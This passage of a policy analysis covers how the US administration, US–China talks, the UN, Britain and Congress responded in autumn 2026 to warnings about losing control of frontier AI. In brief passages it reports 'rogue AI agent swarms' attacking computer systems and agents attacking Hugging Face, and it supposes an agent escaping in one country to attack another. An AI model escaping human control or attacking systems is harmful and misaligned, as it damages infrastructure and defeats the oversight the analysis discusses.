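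The administration's actions are hard to reconcile with the word "hoax." It had restricted models because of their hacking abilities, and Bessent had discussed uncontrolled AI agents with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, before the Chinese president's visit that month. Unlike Trump's argument, Bessent's can hold even if the danger is real, as long as it is smaller than the danger of falling behind.

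In an interview Axios published on 3 October, Bessent was asked about executives who feared losing control of their models and replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He said the administration wanted "safe acceleration" and that responsibility lay with the people at the companies. This seems to contradict his statement that America can't pause, unless he meant that one company could slow down while the others kept the country ahead. That company would face the problem the July signers had described.

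The next day Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to deal with AI. He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with three other officials. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the force would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

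Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. In mid-October it began a 120-day programme and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It can't impose the fines in the FRONTIER Act if a company fails to report, but companies have reason to cooperate with senior officials in a government that has already blocked their products.

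The task force is also meant to implement a White House "Accord on Super Intelligence" alongside six frontier developers. Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such an organisation could standardise tests and incident reports quickly, but it might not be able to arrange a slowdown because the administration dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption that autumn.

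In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if guardrails mean voluntary tests, incident reports and occasional intervention. Trump's tone had changed considerably since September, but his administration had still not accepted binding rules for developers.

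### The talks with China

At the Beijing summit in May, the United States and China planned a protocol on best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

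Accounts differ on how firm the September agreement was. In October Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a process for the two countries to notify each other when something went wrong, and that he thought Beijing would agree. On 10 November he said the two sides had already agreed on a direct channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They may have agreed on the idea in September but still had to settle how it would work.

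Bessent expected the two governments to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He called the talks a dialogue on "superintelligence", but that is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI and does not mean the governments were negotiating a limit on systems far more capable than people.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said they also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of that agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*,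 2026).

| Point | Who reports it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on advanced AI | The United States | Bessent's prepared remarks of 10 November |
| Direct channel for serious incidents | The United States | The same remarks |
| Need for "joint guardrails" | Trump | A statement without details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" | China | China's account of the Shenzhen talks |
| People involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent | A statement, with nothing in the written accounts |

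Every point in the table comes from one government's description of the talks, and none limits how fast either country develops AI. The military point doesn't address the danger of automated AI research, because a country can keep people in charge of its weapons while its companies automate that research. "Human control" may also mean very different things in practice. For example, a person who approves thousands of an agent's decisions a day is formally in control but may understand few of them.

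The incident channel could still be useful. If an agent escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick warning could help defenders and make the victim less likely to mistake the attack for a deliberate one. Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it, and two rival militaries could react much more dangerously to the same uncertainty. The channel will work only if companies tell their own governments promptly and those governments are willing to admit an embarrassing failure.

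Exchanging test methods could also prepare the two sides for a verified agreement, because inspectors need common ways to measure what a model can do. But inspectors also need access to data centres, and neither government has announced any. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The United Nations and the British compact

In September, technology chief executives also urged the United Nations to act, Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The UN includes nearly every country, so it could help spread a common standard. But its General Assembly can't force governments to slow AI development, and the United States and China can each veto binding Security Council decisions. Trump rejected global control of AI when he appeared at the UN that month. The UN can give governments a place to negotiate, but Washington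 and Beijing would still have to agree.

Britain hopes to use a smaller forum, the G20, which it will lead in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain wants G20 members, who include the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

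The US and Chinese governments already say they support human control, so they might accept that principle fairly easily. The independent checks would be harder to agree on but more valuable, because they could show whether a developer was keeping its promises. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and Burnham's four subjects do not include a limit on training or a way to trigger a slowdown.

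The compact is still a proposal, and Britain would be asking other countries to accept principles before it had its own dedicated AI law. A parliamentary committee called for such a law in September, but Burnham has indicated the international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

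## What Congress did with the warnings

In the three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI. House leaders nevertheless kept to their plan to meet for four days the following week and then recess until after the November election. In the Senate, one member blocked Kennedy's kill switch bill, and talks on a broader bill stalled. By early December, Congress had not set a federal safety standard for frontier models.

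### The first reactions

Most of the members who spoke up were Democrats, but some were Republicans. Axios reports that Sen. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who usually stresses beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to convene a "special session on AI", according to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

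These members agreed on less than they appeared to. Gold reports that Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which describes deliberate misuse better than the loss of control Coxon feared. Luna asked for a meeting but not for any particular law. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the House kill switch bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking. Rep. Greg Casar wanted hearings and a vote on the superintelligence ban.

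Some Democrats were unconvinced. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), an anonymous lawmaker, the senior Democrat on one committee, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The article quotes no specific objection to Coxon's argument. The lawmaker did accept that Congress needed to understand AI better.

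"Dozens" is also a small part of Congress, since even 100 members would be less than a fifth of the 535 who can vote. A member gives up almost nothing by calling for action, whereas a leader who schedules a vote has to use floor time, choose one bill over its rivals and make colleagues take a recorded position. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that AI regulation did not even get much discussion at their policy lunch on 15 September (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

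### Four days in the House

Congress was already short of time before the warnings. Duball (2026) reports in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that on 21 July the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August Rep. Suhas Subramanyam (Democrat, Virginia) was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing AI systems. By the time Coxon resigned, the House had four working days left before the election.

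A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). House Republican leaders gave no sign that they would delay it. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) report in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* that Rep. Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican on the FRONTIER Act, doubted that "staying in more weeks in September" would produce a law.

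House members can force a vote against the speaker's wishes through a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. They can use one only after a bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days, which are roughly the days the House meets. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill presented both bills on 23 July, shortly before the summer recess, so a petition could not have worked before the election.

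Johnson planned to bring up one AI-related bill that week, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to stop data centres from raising other customers' electricity bills. Kight and colleagues write that until that weekend much of the AI debate in Washington, and in the Senate campaigns, had been about data centres and the power they use. Republicans wanted to show voters that they would not have to pay for that power. The House was therefore responding to a different public worry about AI from Coxon's.

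Johnson thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated. He said companies could "self-regulate" and were free to slow down, but that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Saying that companies are free to slow down does not answer the July signers' argument that competition keeps any company from doing so alone. The argument about China applies to the Sanders–Casar bill but much less to the FRONTIER Act, which would let companies keep developing more capable models.

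Johnson also told reporters that Congress "is not the expert" because its members do not work in the frontier labs. That is a fair description, but it is also a reason to hold hearings.

### The Democrats who looked to 2027

Democrats could not schedule votes in either chamber, and many of them spoke of dealing with AI after winning a majority. Rep. Joe Morelle of New York said it should be a top priority "in the next Congress". Rep. Greg Landsman of Ohio said the national debt would take decades to fix, but called regulating AI "so straightforward" because even the industry wanted it.

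A party that expects to win has some reason to wait, because it can then write the bill and choose which one reaches the floor. But a new majority would still face the same president and would probably still need Republican votes in the Senate. Waiting also delays legislation, which matters a great deal if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right.

Landsman's remark also overlooks how much the bills differ. Each of them gives the main power to someone else:

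| Proposal | Who would hold the main power |
|---|---|
| House kill switch bill | Department of Homeland Security |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | Department of Commerce |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The choice of department affects how openly the government would work. Rep. Lori Trahan said her bill kept AI safety in the Commerce Department so that it would not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Different congressional committees oversee these departments, and each prefers a bill that leaves it in charge.

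### The Senate negotiations

The bill with the best prospects had not yet been introduced. Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was writing it with Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota. Gold's sources thought it might appear within a week. Frontier AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft.

*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the negotiators were considering making companies demonstrate reasonable precautions against harm, which lawyers call a duty of care. Such a duty can adapt to new dangers because it doesn't list every forbidden act, but companies may not know what counts as reasonable until a regulator or court decides. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also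 have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

Republicans held 53 seats, so Thune needed at least seven votes from the Democratic side to end debate, even if every Republican agreed. He wanted a "light touch", which Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had opposed. Cantwell, who was not part of the negotiations, called for independent testing and would not accept an override of state laws in return for a weak federal standard.

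Republicans had also disagreed over state AI laws, and in December 2025 that split kept a ban on such laws out of the annual defence bill (Everett, 2025, *AI regulation delays plague Congress*). Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opposed the ban but said Congress should do something. A bill that overrode state laws therefore risked losing votes in both parties, while a bill that left them in place would offer less to companies that wanted a single national rule.

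OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". But on 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said their committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that he was frustrated and that they still had no bipartisan agreement, so the committee would have to wait until the lame-duck session to amend and vote on any bill.

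Reporters had predicted this outcome two weeks earlier, for somewhat different reasons. On 16 September Everett and Gold wrote that the window for action before the election was "essentially shut". Solender emphasised the short calendar and the leaders' lack of urgency. The Associated Press, in PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), blamed "political intransigence". Roll Call reported that neither party had united behind a plan and that some members doubted Congress needed to act at all.

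Leaders' refusal to compromise explains the outcome fairly well in the House but less well in the Senate. Johnson controlled the House schedule and did not think the danger justified a broad bill. Thune also had power over the schedule in the Senate, but he was helping to write the bill. The main obstacle there was disagreement among the negotiators over what it should contain.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal letter

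In mid-September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the AI Risk Evaluation Act and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". They had introduced the bill in the autumn of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). It would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senators' argument that recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what agents could do to computer systems. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". This was a modest request that a president who dislikes regulation could accept, since it would formalize something his officials already do. But the senators were competing for floor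 time with Thune's own unfinished bill.

### Hearings, a briefing and a select committee

Critics also wanted Congress to learn more about the danger. Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise wrote on 9 September that the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no AI hearings for the next four months and was prioritizing a bill on college sports, according to Common Dreams.

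Sen. Bernie Sanders planned his own briefing on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers", with outside experts, for senators of both parties in the week of 14 September. A senator outside the majority can organise a briefing without a committee chair's permission. A briefing is a weaker tool than a hearing because committees can compel witnesses to appear and companies to hand over documents, and they usually question witnesses in public.

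Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed that Congress create a bipartisan select committee devoted solely to AI. Rep. Ted Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Some members objected that it might intrude on existing committees' territory, but most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance. In September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries of New York had not decided whether to create one if his party won.

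AI affects the work of so many committees that a single group of members and staff who understood it would be useful. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported a select committee for this reason, saying it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn so much about AI when a new panel could do the work. But select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor, so the existing committees would still have to write the law, and they might wait until the new one had finished studying the problem.

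### Public opinion

Polls that autumn found widespread concern about AI. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly.

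The two questions measure different things. Quinnipiac's 73% combines people who are very worried with those who are only somewhat worried, and people can worry about an outcome without thinking it likely. AP-NORC's question did not mention extinction, so someone worried about jobs or electricity prices could also answer "too fast". Neither result shows how many people would support a pause or a particular bill.

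Neither shows how many people would change their vote over AI. A person can be very concerned about human survival and still choose a Senate candidate because of food prices. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Members of Congress therefore had little reason to fear losing their seats if they left Washington without passing a law, and Republicans who worried about voters could point to a data-centre bill.

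### The election and the lame-duck session

On 3 November the Democrats won control of both chambers (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*; Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). They gained seven Republican-held Senate seats to reach at least 54, and the Associated Press estimated that they would have about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026).

Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, and treats this as a sign that investors expected the new Congress to affect AI. Share prices move for many reasons, so the fall is weak evidence about which bill might pass.

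The old Congress can pass laws until 3 January 2027, and Republicans still control its schedule. The election gave Thune and Cruz a reason to settle in December, while they could still decide what reached the floor. Democrats who disliked the override of state laws could expect better terms a few weeks later, so they had a reason to wait.

The annual defence bill is a possible shortcut, but it works best for measures that few people oppose, as the failed attempt to add a ban on state AI laws showed in 2025. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asked for safety, ethical and legal limits in the fiscal year 2027 bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). These limits would govern how the Defense Department develops and uses military AI, but they would not slow down frontier companies or require them to report losing control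 of a model.

In early December, a federal standard was still only a possibility for the next Congress, according to Smith, and companies still faced different state laws. States were also continuing to pass new ones. On 9 September, while members of Congress were reacting to Coxon, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, with OpenAI's support. Each new state law gives Congress another reason to set a national rule, but also increases what states could lose if it does.

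### What the new majority could pass

The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need at each stage in the new Congress if every member voted and all Democrats supported it. It uses 255 Democrats in the House and 54 in the Senate.

| Stage | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 35 |
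| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 13 |

House Democrats could pass a bill without the votes of 37 of their own members. In the Senate, they might win over six Republicans, since Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy had all supported some kind of AI legislation. But the four wanted different things, and Kennedy thought most of his Republican colleagues did not want to regulate AI. Overriding a veto looks much harder, because it would take the votes of 13 Republican senators. President Trump said in November that he opposed any "robust regulation".

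The Democrats also have to agree with one another. Mesa notes that the new members include at least five candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, as well as moderates who won Senate seats in states Trump had carried. After the party gained control of the White House and both chambers in January 2021, internal disputes helped defeat President Biden's Build Back Better spending plan. Democrats could split in a similar way over AI, with some members wanting the Sanders–Casar pause and others preferring audits.

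Committee leadership will also change, because the senior Democrat on a committee usually becomes its chair when the party wins a majority. Cantwell could replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee and insist on independent testing. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong could also become a committee chair in January.

The new House majority can take some steps without the president or 60 senators. If Jeffries becomes speaker, he could quickly hold a House vote on creating a select committee. Committees could hold the hearings that critics asked for in September. They could also subpoena the full version of METR's report on Anthropic, as Kelsey Piper has proposed.
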